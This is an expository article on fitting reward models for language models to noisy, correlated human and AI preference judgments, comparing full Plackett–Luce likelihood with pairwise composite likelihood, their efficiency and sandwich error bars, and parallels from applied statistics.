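# Trading statistical efficiency for robustness when fitting reward models to noisy judgments

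## Reward models, noisy judgments and two ways to fit them

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train large language models on these scores to improve qualities, such as helpfulness or good tone, that no program can check directly. To create the reward model, people or AI systems judge which responses are better, and a fitting procedure adjusts the function until its scores account for those judgments as well as possible.

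The judgments are noisy, since two annotators often disagree and one annotator may reverse a judgment within days. They are also correlated, because one person judges many responses and a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons from the same sitting. Whoever fits the model can describe these correlations mathematically or treat every comparison as independent. Describing them extracts more information from the data if the description is right, while ignoring them loses some information but requires fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

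### What goes in and what comes out

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by the source of the feedback (people or AI) and its type (demonstrations, goals or preferences). Preferences are the type usually used for language models. An annotator may pick the better of two responses, rank a longer list, or rate each response on a scale. Two unequal ratings imply a preference between those responses.

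Some annotators also record how much better the winner is, with labels that run from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Earlier methods handled such labels with hand-picked numbers. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried subtracting a margin from the score difference, 3 for the strongest preference down to 0 for the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead places cut-points along the scale of score differences and learns them from the data together with the scores.

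The reward model's scores have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training pushes the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on a benchmark of held-out judgments is a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, but is necessary and not sufficient for success in RLHF.

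In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon published in September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages. They saved the learned reward model for the last stage because they considered it the signal most open to gaming. That stage raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by an AI.

Other developers do not use fitted scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training only on tasks with automatic correctness checks, so that a reward model's noise cannot overwhelm the training signal. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the language model itself grades hard-to-check answers, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

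### From scores to probabilities

Fitting scores to judgments requires a rule that connects the two. The usual rule for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, under which response A beats response B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a picture of a wavering judge, who perceives each reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the Bradley–Terry formula results exactly.

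Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the result. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets, the *rejected* responses in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the *preferred* responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. These averages do not show that the Arena responses are better, because the scores have no common zero point across datasets.

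The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings. The judge chooses the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(reward). For K responses numbered in ranked order,

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)).

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards 1.39, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are about 4, 2 and 1. A is chosen first with probability 4/7, and B is then chosen over C with probability 2/3. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%.

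### Likelihood, and how statisticians grade an estimate

Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and A wins 80. For any proposed reward gap d, the Bradley–Terry model gives this record the probability σ(d)⁸⁰ × (1 − σ(d))²⁰. This probability, as a function of d, is the *likelihood*, and *maximum likelihood* means choosing the d that makes it largest. Here that is d = 1.39, where σ(d) = 0.8. The same method works for a neural network, which has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one gap. Software minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, because the logarithm turns a long product into a sum, which is easier to handle.

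An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true value as data accumulate. Its variance measures how much its estimates would vary across repeated datasets. Its *efficiency* is the variance of the best estimator under the correct model divided by its own variance. The best possible efficiency is 1, and an estimator with an efficiency of 0.8 needs about 25% more data to reach the same precision.

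*Misspecification* means that the assumed model does not contain the process that produced the data. With more data, the estimate usually still converges, but only to what statisticians call the pseudo-true value.

### One ranking, two objectives

Now let an annotator return the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, with the same rewards as before. The *full likelihood* is the probability a model gives to all the data jointly, including the dependence among judgments. Under Plackett–Luce it multiplies two successive choices:

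4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21 ≈ 0.381.

The *pairwise objective* breaks the ranking into A over B, A over C and B over C, and multiplies the three Bradley–Terry probabilities as if the comparisons were independent:

2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 16/45 ≈ 0.356.

Both products contain the same factor for B over C, so they differ only in how they treat A's win. The full likelihood treats it as one choice out of three, with probability 4/7 ≈ 0.571. The pairwise objective treats it as two independent wins, with probability 2/3 × 4/5 ≈ 0.533, even though a response that has beaten one rival is more likely to have beaten the other. In a ranking, A above B and B above C also imply A above C, yet the pairwise objective counts that third comparison as additional evidence. It also assigns probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain. With these rewards, three independent comparisons would form a cycle (A over B, B over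 C, C over A, or the reverse) 8 times in 45, about 18%.

The pairwise objective still works because the likelihood for each pair is correct on its own. Three of the six rankings put A above B, and their Plackett–Luce probabilities add up to 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 2/3, which matches the Bradley–Terry probability. The objective is an example of a *composite likelihood*, a (possibly weighted) product of likelihoods for small pieces of the data.

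Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two methods for rewards that are a linear function of known features. They proved that both converge to the true rewards if Plackett–Luce holds, and that the full likelihood is more efficient in large samples. The developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, had already used the split version, which turns each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, describes the same drawback of splitting, which keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

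That advantage depends on people ranking as Plackett–Luce describes, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Under the model, comparisons within one ranking are independent if they have no response in common. A researcher could therefore put several copies of responses A and B in one list and get several independent comparisons of A with B. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calculates how much data this would save but concedes that the saving is probably an artefact of the model. A person who prefers A would presumably put every copy of A above every copy of B.

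### Three things "robust" can mean

In the example of the copied responses, each single comparison of A with B may follow Bradley–Terry perfectly well while the formula for the whole ranking is wrong. Tolerance of a wrong or missing joint distribution is one meaning of robustness, and it is the only one that composite likelihood is designed to provide. The pairwise objective contains no formula for how the comparisons hang together, so no error in such a formula can bias its estimates. (Honest error bars still require a variance formula that allows for the links.)

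The fit can also go wrong when the model of the pairwise comparisons is itself wrong. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No three rewards can produce that cycle. Given equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit assigns all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it has. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that such a fit generally finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. When the pair model is wrong, the fitted rewards therefore depend partly on which pairs people chose to collect.

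The third meaning is tolerance of wrong labels, where an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. If one label in ten flips at random, a response that should win 80% of its comparisons wins only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded ones, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Splitting rankings into pairs doesn't help, because any error in a ranking carries over to its pairs, so protecting against wrong labels requires changing the loss function.

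### How often annotators disagree

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected judgments on 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Three experts from a pool of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases by keeping the two best reports for each question, because a model learns less from lopsided pairs.

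An agreement rate of 71.4% is possible even if none of the labels are mistakes. If every pair had a favourite that each expert independently chose with probability 0.827, two experts would agree 0.827² + 0.173² = 71.4% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.827 when the reward gap is about 1.56.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, which looks too pessimistic. In the case just described, a model that always picked the favourite would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority vote of three about 92% of the time. The ceiling is 71.4% only if each expert's choice is a coin toss on some pairs and the experts are unanimous on all the rest.

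Agreement looks lower when annotators have more answers to choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.3%. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which used five annotators per conversation turn, reports full agreement on about a quarter of items.

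Ties can explain much of this. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time but avoided opposite verdicts 90.0% of the time. In a dataset that forbids ties, many of those near-agreements would presumably become random choices.

People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46. The sample is tiny and the task differs from judging research reports, but the result suggests that two people can disagree about 30% of the time without differing in taste.

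AI judges are more consistent, but they are not interchangeable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single AI judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different AI judges agreed 76% of the time. The paper also cites older figures for human agreement of 81% on the benchmark MT-Bench and 66% on the public voting site Chatbot Arena. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Some AI judges favour whichever response comes first, and averaging repeated trials does not remove that bias. If one such judge labels a whole dataset, every label is subject to the same bias.

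## Writing a composite likelihood and finding its true uncertainty

The pairwise objective belongs to a large family that the statistician Bruce Lindsay defined in 1988. Varin, Reid and Firth, in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, give the definition in its usual form. Choose a set of M events that concern parts of the data. For each one, let Lₘ(θ) be the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to what actually happened. The composite likelihood is the weighted product

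CL(θ) = L₁(θ)^w₁ × L₂(θ)^w₂ × … × L_M(θ)^w_M,

where the analyst picks the weights w, none of them negative. For a reward model, θ is the list of rewards or the adjustable numbers in the network, a typical event is "A above B", and the weights are often all 1.

The pieces can be marginal or conditional. A marginal piece gives the probability of one part of the data and ignores the rest. In a ranking of nine responses, "A above B" is marginal because its probability sums over every possible placing of the other seven. A conditional piece gives the probability of one part of the data given another part. Julian Besag used conditional pieces for spatial data in 1974, well before the general definition. In a grid of plots that each hold a healthy or diseased plant, for example, neighbouring plots influence one another, and the joint probability of the whole grid is usually too hard to compute.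 Besag instead multiplied together the probabilities of each plot's state given its neighbours. This product is called the pseudolikelihood.

The name "pairwise likelihood" can mislead, because in statistics it usually means a product of joint probabilities, each covering two measurements. In the pairwise objective for rankings, each term covers a single win or loss. If the wins and losses count as the measurements, a statistician would call this objective an *independence likelihood*.

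People usually use composite likelihood to avoid a hard computation. Plackett–Luce gives little reason to do this, because its full likelihood is a short formula. But if the judge's random errors are Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the probability of a ranking is an integral with no closed form, while the probability for each pair stays simple. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, fitted such Gaussian models to simulated rankings by breaking the rankings into pairs, which was faster and more accurate than the best earlier algorithm.

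### Why the estimate converges

Suppose A beats B with probability p = σ(d), where d is the reward gap. The gradient of the observed outcome's log-probability with respect to d is 1 − p if A wins and −p if A loses. At the true gap, its mean is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. With p = 0.8, on average four comparisons in five have a gradient of 0.2 and the fifth has a gradient of −0.8.

Any correctly modelled piece behaves this way. Its probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their derivatives add up to 0, and that sum is the mean gradient. As Reid (2013), in *Aspects of likelihood inference*, points out, the gradient of the whole composite log-likelihood then also has mean zero at the truth. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the terms are strongly dependent. This is why the dependence among comparisons needs no model. (A wrongly modelled piece breaks the argument, since its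 mean gradient at the truth is generally not zero.)

Each piece's expected log-probability is highest at the true θ, so their weighted sum is highest there too. This maximum is unique if the pieces together determine θ, whereas a zero mean gradient alone does not rule out other solutions. For rankings, determining θ requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. Zhao and Xia proved that the Plackett–Luce version of the objective then has a single peak, if the weight for a pair of items does not depend on which of them won. Neural networks have no such guarantee under either the composite or the full likelihood.

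Han and Xu (2023) analyze the pairwise fit in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*. If every ranking contributes all its pairs with equal weight, the fitted rewards make each item's expected rank, averaged over the rankings it appears in, equal to its observed average rank. The method is sound for the same reason that estimating a mean from an average is sound. Han and Xu also prove that the estimates converge when the number of items grows along with the data, as long as the comparisons connect the items well enough.

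"More data" here means more independent rankings. Varin and colleagues warn that an estimate can fail to converge when the data grow only by adding to one dependent sequence, which might be the case if a single annotator supplied every judgment.

### Curvature, gradient variance and the sandwich

Let u be the gradient that one ranking contributes, summed over all its pairs, and suppose there are n independent rankings. Two matrices describe u at the true parameters θ₀:

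- H, the expected curvature, is minus the mean derivative of u. It measures how sharply the objective peaks.
- J is the variance of u. It measures how much the gradient changes from one ranking to the next.

At the estimate θ̂ the average gradient is zero. Near the truth the average gradient falls along a roughly straight line with slope H, so if ū is its value at θ₀,

0 ≈ ū − H(θ̂ − θ₀), and therefore θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ū.

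Since ū has variance J/n, the estimate has variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, with J as the filling. The inverse of H⁻¹JH⁻¹ is the Godambe information,

G = HJ⁻¹H.

For a correct full likelihood, H equals J, and G reduces to H. Standard software relies on that equality when it computes error bars from the curvature alone. The equality usually fails for composite likelihoods, and *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (Xu, Reid and Xu, 2016) calls such an objective *information-biased*. The name can mislead, because the bias is in the apparent amount of information, and the estimate itself can still be consistent.

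Copying the data shows what goes wrong. If a clerk enters every comparison twice, u doubles, so H doubles and J quadruples. The sandwich variance does not change, as it should not, since nobody has learned anything. The curvature-only variance H⁻¹/n is cut in half. Partial copies have a milder version of the same effect. If m pieces have equal curvature and every two of their gradients have correlation ρ, then for a single parameter

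J/H = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This ratio is the true variance divided by the variance calculated from the curvature alone. Error bars based only on the curvature are too small when the correlation is positive and too large when it is negative.

Estimating H is easy because it is an average. To estimate J, the analyst adds up the gradients within each ranking, squares the total (or, with several parameters, takes its outer product), and averages over rankings. Squaring each pair's gradient separately would leave out the cross-terms, which capture the dependence between pairs. If one annotator supplies many rankings, the analyst has to sum over all of that annotator's rankings before squaring. Simulating new datasets from a fitted model can also give error bars, but as Varin and colleagues note, this requires a joint model of the data, which a composite likelihood is meant to avoid.

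Zhu and colleagues derived the same sandwich formula for reward models with fixed features, which in practice means fitting only the last layer of a language model. H is then small enough to invert. For a whole network with billions of parameters, H is too large to invert, and the formula is mainly a guide to what a method that needs less computation should approximate.

The full likelihood's advantage also has an exact expression. Write v for the full likelihood's gradient and I for its information. Xu and colleagues use the fact that H is the covariance between u and v to show that

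I − G = Var(v − HJ⁻¹u).

The right-hand side is the variance of the part of the full gradient that no linear function of the composite gradient can reproduce. Since a variance cannot be negative, the composite estimate never has a smaller large-sample variance than the full-likelihood estimate when the joint model is correct, and the two are equal only if u determines v linearly. The pairs seem to do better under Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample error bounds, because the bound for the full likelihood grows with the length of the ranking and the bound for the pairs does not, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.

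### Rankings of items with equal rewards

The calculation can be done entirely by hand for rankings of K items under Plackett–Luce when all K true rewards are equal, which makes every ordering equally likely. Only differences between rewards are identifiable, so the calculation concerns *contrasts*, combinations of rewards whose coefficients add up to zero, such as r_A − r_B. By symmetry, H, J and I each multiply every contrast by a single number. If the information per ranking is c, the estimated gap between two items has variance 2/(nc) after n rankings.

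Start with the full likelihood. When m items remain, a given item is still among them with probability m/K, and the judge picks it next with probability 1/m. Its gradient at that stage has variance (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Gradients from different stages are uncorrelated, so the total variance for one item is

Σₘ (m/K)(1/m)(1 − 1/m) = (K − H_K)/K,

where m runs from 1 to K and H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K (a number, unrelated to the matrix H). The gradients of the K items add up to zero, and allowing for this means dividing by 1 − 1/K. The full information on contrasts is therefore

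I = (K − H_K)/(K − 1).

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derives the matrix behind this formula while proving a limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be.

For the pairwise objective, each comparison has curvature 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and adding up the pairs gives H = K/4 on contrasts. An item's gradient is the number of rivals it beat minus half the number it faced, which equals (K + 1)/2 minus its rank. A rank that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to K has variance (K² − 1)/12. Dividing by 1 − 1/K as before gives J = K(K + 1)/12. Then

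G = H²/J = 3K/(4(K + 1)) and J/H = (K + 1)/3.

The last ratio agrees with the formula for correlated pieces. Each item takes part in K − 1 comparisons, and any two of its results have correlation 1/3, so the formula gives 1 + (K − 2)/3 = (K + 1)/3.

| Items ranked (K) | Full information | All-pairs information | Efficiency of all pairs | True variance ÷ curvature-only variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
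| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.964 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.939 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.893 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 0.771 | 0.675 | 0.875 | 3.33 |
| very large | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | no limit |

The loss of efficiency is modest. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to rank no more than seven options. With seven, the pairwise objective needs about 12% more rankings than the full likelihood to reach the same precision. Han and Xu also found in simulations that the standard deviation of the pairwise estimates was only slightly larger.

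The error bars are a bigger problem. A ranking of nine responses gives the pairwise fit 1.35 times as much information about the gap between A and B as one direct comparison would (0.675 against 0.5), but the curvature of the pairwise likelihood overstates this as 4.5 times. A nominal 95% interval computed from the curvature would therefore contain the true gap only about 72% of the time.

Han and Xu consider uncertainty easier to calculate with pairs than with the full likelihood. Their variance formula for the full likelihood goes through every possible ordering, so with eight items it takes 720 times as much work as the formula for pairs. They left the full likelihood out of an analysis of horse races for this reason. The advantage looks smaller if one uses the curvature at the observed rankings, which doesn't require listing the orderings. Reid's summary of the standard theory includes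 that version.

The three-item case shows where the pairwise objective loses information. Under the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, an item's gradient is +0.67 for first place, +0.17 for second and −0.83 for last. Under the pairwise objective, it is +1, 0 and −1. The squared correlation between the two sets of gradients is 0.964, which is the efficiency in the table. The pairwise gradients are evenly spaced, whereas under Plackett–Luce last place is stronger evidence than first place.

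The difference shows when one annotator returns A ≻ B ≻ C and another returns C ≻ B ≻ A. All three items have an average rank of 2, so the pairwise fit gives them equal rewards, but the full likelihood puts B about 0.35 above the others. B lost two three-way choices and won two two-way choices, and two wins are more than the 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/3 expected if all three items had equal rewards. Zhao and Xia use the same two rankings in an example with unequal weights, where B comes out 0.41 ahead. All three methods would converge to the same rewards if Plackett–Luce held and the number of rankings kept growing. The full likelihood's extra emphasis on last place helps only if real annotators choose it carefully enough, which is an empirical question.

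The figures in the table hold only at equal rewards. With rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C, as in the earlier example, the sandwich formula gives an efficiency of 0.99 for the gap between A and B, 0.96 for A and C, and 0.93 for B and C. For the same three gaps, the true variance is 1.19, 1.30 and 1.39 times the curvature-only variance. Most of the efficiency loss is now in the comparison between the two weaker responses.

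### Likelihood-ratio tests and model selection

A likelihood-ratio test compares the best fit with the best fit under some restriction, such as "A and B have equal rewards". For a full likelihood, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples if the restriction is true. The composite version follows a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, each with one degree of freedom. When the test fixes every parameter, the weights are the eigenvalues of JH⁻¹. (Reid's article prints the inverse, J⁻¹H, but the derivation gives JH⁻¹.)

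When all the rewards are equal, every weight is (K + 1)/3. With rankings of nine items, an analyst who used the ordinary chi-squared table at the 5% level would then wrongly reject the hypothesis that A and B are equal in 28% of cases, and the hypothesis that all nine are equal in 79%.

In this example, dividing the statistic by (K + 1)/3 fully corrects the test. Usually the weights differ, and Varin and colleagues describe several approximate corrections. The simplest divides the statistic by the average weight, which corrects its mean but not its spread. A refinement also adjusts the degrees of freedom. A Wald test instead divides the squared estimate by its sandwich variance. This ratio follows the ordinary chi-squared distribution, but the result can depend on how the analyst parametrises the model.

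Model selection needs a similar change. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises a model by twice its number of parameters, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) by the number of parameters times log n. The composite versions replace the number of parameters with the trace of JH⁻¹. For rankings of nine equal items, the eight free rewards count as 8 × 10/3 ≈ 27 parameters. An analyst who kept the ordinary count would too often choose too large a model.

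Ng and Joe (2014), in *Model comparison with composite likelihood information criteria*, proved that even after the correction, composite AIC selects the larger of two nested models more often than ordinary AIC does in large samples when the smaller one is true. The gap depends on how unequal the weights are. But in one set of their simulations, with 100 clusters of four correlated measurements, the two criteria chose the same model in 885 to 960 of every 1,000 datasets. Composite BIC selects a true smaller model with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, but it is slower than composite AIC to detect a small real effect.

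More often, people choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out judgments. Held-out pairs from the same ranking are correlated too, so the error bar on that accuracy has to account for the correlation.

### When more pieces make the estimate worse

Unlike with a full likelihood, where extra data never reduce the information, adding data to a composite likelihood can reduce it even if the new data are correctly modelled and independent of everything else.

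Xu and colleagues give a small example in which three measurements share an unknown mean. The first two have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the third is independent of them with variance 2. If ρ = −0.8, the errors in the first two largely cancel, and their average has variance 0.1. Multiplying in the third measurement's likelihood raises the variance of the estimate to 0.144. The composite likelihood omits the correlation between the first two, so it gives the third a weight of 1/5 when the best weight is 1/21.

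Knowing the true value of one parameter can also make the estimate of another less precise. In another of their examples, three equally correlated Gaussian measurements have a common variance. If the true correlation is −0.4, fixing the common variance at its true value more than doubles the variance of the pairwise estimate of the correlation, compared with estimating both together. Using larger pieces doesn't always help either. Xu and colleagues also construct binary data for which a product over pairs of measurements does worse than a product over single ones.

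Both Gaussian examples involve negative correlation, which may seem remote from preference data, but positive correlation also causes trouble by giving long rankings too much influence. Suppose annotators compare each of the 36 pairs among nine equally good responses four times, with all 144 comparisons independent. The information on contrasts is 9. Now add one complete ranking of the nine, split into 36 more pairs with weight 1. H rises from 9 to 11.25, but J rises from 9 to 16.5, so the Godambe information falls to 11.25²/16.5 ≈ 7.7. The full likelihood would have raised it to 9.8. These are large-sample figures for a dataset that mixes comparisons and rankings in this proportion. When independent comparisons make up nearly all of the data, adding a ranking of six or more items as pairs with weight 1 always lowers the precision at equal rewards.

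Weighting each of the ranking's pairs by 3/(K + 1), here 0.3, makes the ranking's contributions to H and J equal and raises the information to 9.7. If all the rankings in a dataset have the same length, a common weight has no effect, because it cancels out of H⁻¹JH⁻¹. The loss of information comes from mixing sources whose comparisons are correlated to different degrees.

Another option is to use only pieces for which H equals J, so that the curvature alone gives valid error bars. Hajek and colleagues study one such scheme, which keeps only pairs with no item in common because these are independent under Plackett–Luce. But a ranking of four items yields only two such pairs out of six, and at equal rewards the information per ranking is 0.33, compared with 0.60 for all pairs and 0.64 for the full likelihood. Keeping only the top choice also makes H equal J, but reduces the information to 0.25.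 Keeping all six pairs and estimating J gives valid error bars about a quarter narrower than those from the two pairs with no shared item.

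## What composite likelihood has cost in applied statistics

Unlike Plackett–Luce, many models in applied statistics have a full likelihood that nobody can compute in practice. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states the usual expectation for such problems, which is that pairwise likelihood usually loses some efficiency if the full model is correct but may be more stable. The efficiency loss is hardest to measure where people need pairwise likelihood most, because there is no full-likelihood estimate to compare the pairwise estimate with. Many published figures for this loss therefore come from small or simplified versions of the real problems.

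### What made the full likelihood impractical

In spatial statistics, the obstacle is usually inverting a large covariance matrix. If soil moisture measurements at n sites follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlations that fade with distance, computing the likelihood means inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Varin and colleagues describe a way around this that Vecchia published in 1988. Any joint density is a product of conditional densities, one for each measurement given all the earlier ones in some ordering. Vecchia conditioned each measurement on only a few neighbours. Stein and co-authors later improved the efficiency by using blocks of measurements in place of single ones. Caragea and Smith divided the whole map into blocks, which removes the need to choose an ordering. Treating the blocks as independent worked well, but keeping only each block's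 average did poorly.

Another option is to use pairs of sites, which requires only that every two measurements have a bivariate normal distribution. This is much easier to check than joint normality. Bevilacqua and Gaetan (2013), in *Comparing composite likelihood methods based on pairs for spatial Gaussian random fields*, compared three pairwise objectives. *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* (2025) follows their comparison and prefers the plain product of the pairs' joint densities, but rates Vecchia's method as faster and more efficient.

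Extreme events pose a harder problem. Max-stable processes are the standard models for extremes at many stations, such as the year's heaviest rainfall at each one. The formula for their joint density has one term for every way of dividing the stations into groups. Ten stations give 115,975 terms, and thirteen give about 27.6 million. *Flexible Modeling of Nonstationary Extremal Dependence using Spatially-Fused LASSO and Ridge Penalties* (2022) puts the practical limit at about thirteen stations. The formula is short for two stations, and in 2010 Padoan, Ribatet and Sisson used pairs of stations to fit such a model to extreme precipitation in the United States.

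Likelihoods for medical studies that follow patients over time often involve integrals. Suppose a study counts each patient's symptoms on many occasions, and each patient has an unobserved tendency that drifts. The likelihood averages over every path the drift could have taken. Varin and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Henderson and Shimakura, in which the number of terms in the likelihood grows exponentially with the number of occasions. Henderson and Shimakura instead multiplied the probabilities of the counts on pairs of occasions.

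Geneticists face a similar problem because sites close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. The full likelihood of a sample of DNA sequences has to account for all the unobserved family histories that could have produced it. *Composite likelihood methods in statistical genetics* (Larribe and Fearnhead, 2011) attributes the popularity of composite likelihood in the field to the size of the data and its complex dependence. In *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data*, Baskurt and Strug (2016) looked for genes linked to reading disability in large families. They used an independence likelihood, like the pairwise objective for rankings, which multiplies the probabilities of each person's diagnosis as if relatives were independent. They then corrected the apparent strength of the evidence.

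### Five million clothing ratings

The closest parallel to preference data comes from Stitch Fix, an online clothing service. In *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023), Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues analysed about five million ratings of 3,547 items by 744,482 clients. Each rating recorded whether the client considered the item a top-rated fit. Reward-model data have a similar layout, with annotators in place of clients and prompts in place of items.

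In the model, client i gives item j a top rating with probability

Φ(xᵢⱼᵀβ + aᵢ + bⱼ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, xᵢⱼ holds known features such as dress size and material, and β holds their coefficients. The term aᵢ is the client's general readiness to give top ratings and bⱼ is the item's general appeal. Both are unobserved, and the model treats them as draws from normal distributions with variances σ_A² and σ_B². The full likelihood must average over all of them at once. Because clients share items and items share clients, this average does not break into smaller ones, and the result is an integral in more than 700,000 dimensions.

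Bellio and colleagues replaced it with three easier fits:

1. The first treats all ratings as independent. A normal effect that the fit leaves out simply adds to the random noise, which shrinks the coefficients by a known factor. The fit therefore estimates β/√(1 + σ_A² + σ_B²).
2. The second keeps the client effects but ignores the fact that different clients rated the same item. It needs a one-dimensional integral for each client and estimates σ_A²/(1 + σ_B²).
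3. The third does the same for items and estimates σ_B²/(1 + σ_A²).

Solving three equations in three unknowns then gives β and the two variances. Each fit ignores some of the dependence, but Bellio and colleagues proved that the method can still recover the true values as the data grow, if no client or item accounts for a fixed share of the ratings.

The loss of accuracy appears to be small, though the evidence is indirect. In simulations with eight designs, the estimates came close to those of an "oracle" given the true variances, but the oracle starts from the same first fit and so would share any efficiency lost there. A better comparison is with the Laplace method, a standard approximation to the full likelihood. On simulated datasets of up to 100,000 ratings, each method was sometimes slightly more accurate than the other, except that the Laplace method was badly biased for σ_A in some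 designs. Extrapolating to 100 million ratings, the three fits would take about 45 minutes and Laplace more than 12 days.

The error bars were a much bigger problem. An analyst who treated the Stitch Fix ratings as independent would understate the variances of the coefficients by factors of 3 to 954. The worst case was the coefficient for one type of fibre, whose z value (the estimate divided by its standard error) fell from 20 to 0.65 after correction. An item has about 1,400 ratings on average, and its general appeal affects all of them. The evidence about fibres therefore comes from some 3,500 items, and treating the five million ratings as independent makes it look far stronger than it is.

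### When the pairs beat the full-dimensional method

In portfolio risk the main obstacle is the number of parameters. Engle, Pakel and colleagues (2021), in *Fitting Vast Dimensional Time-Varying Covariance Models*, studied models in which the covariance matrix of L assets' returns changes from day to day. In the simplest one, the matrix for day t is

Hₜ = (1 − α − β)Γ + α xₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ᵀ + βHₜ₋₁,

where x is the list of the day's returns and Γ is the long-run covariance matrix. The analyst mainly wants two numbers, α and β, which describe how strongly risk reacts to yesterday's returns and how long it stays high. But Γ contains L(L + 1)/2 unknown entries, or 115,440 for 480 assets. Statisticians call such unknowns *nuisance parameters*, because the analysis needs them but nobody is interested in their values.

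The usual method estimates Γ from the sample covariances, plugs it into the full likelihood and maximises over α and β. With many assets the estimate of Γ is noisy, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors. Engle and colleagues instead averaged the log-likelihoods of pairs of assets. Each pair has its own 2 × 2 version of Γ, all pairs share α and β, and the objective leaves out the dependence between pairs.

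In 2,500 simulations of 2,000 days of returns for 200 assets, generated from a related model with a true α of 0.05, the full-dimensional method gave an average estimate of 0.035, which is 30% too low. The pairwise method showed almost no bias. Real returns showed a similar pattern. As the portfolio grew from 5 to 96 series from the S&P 100, the full-dimensional estimate of α fell from 0.019 to 0.004, while the pairwise estimate moved only from 0.029 to 0.033.

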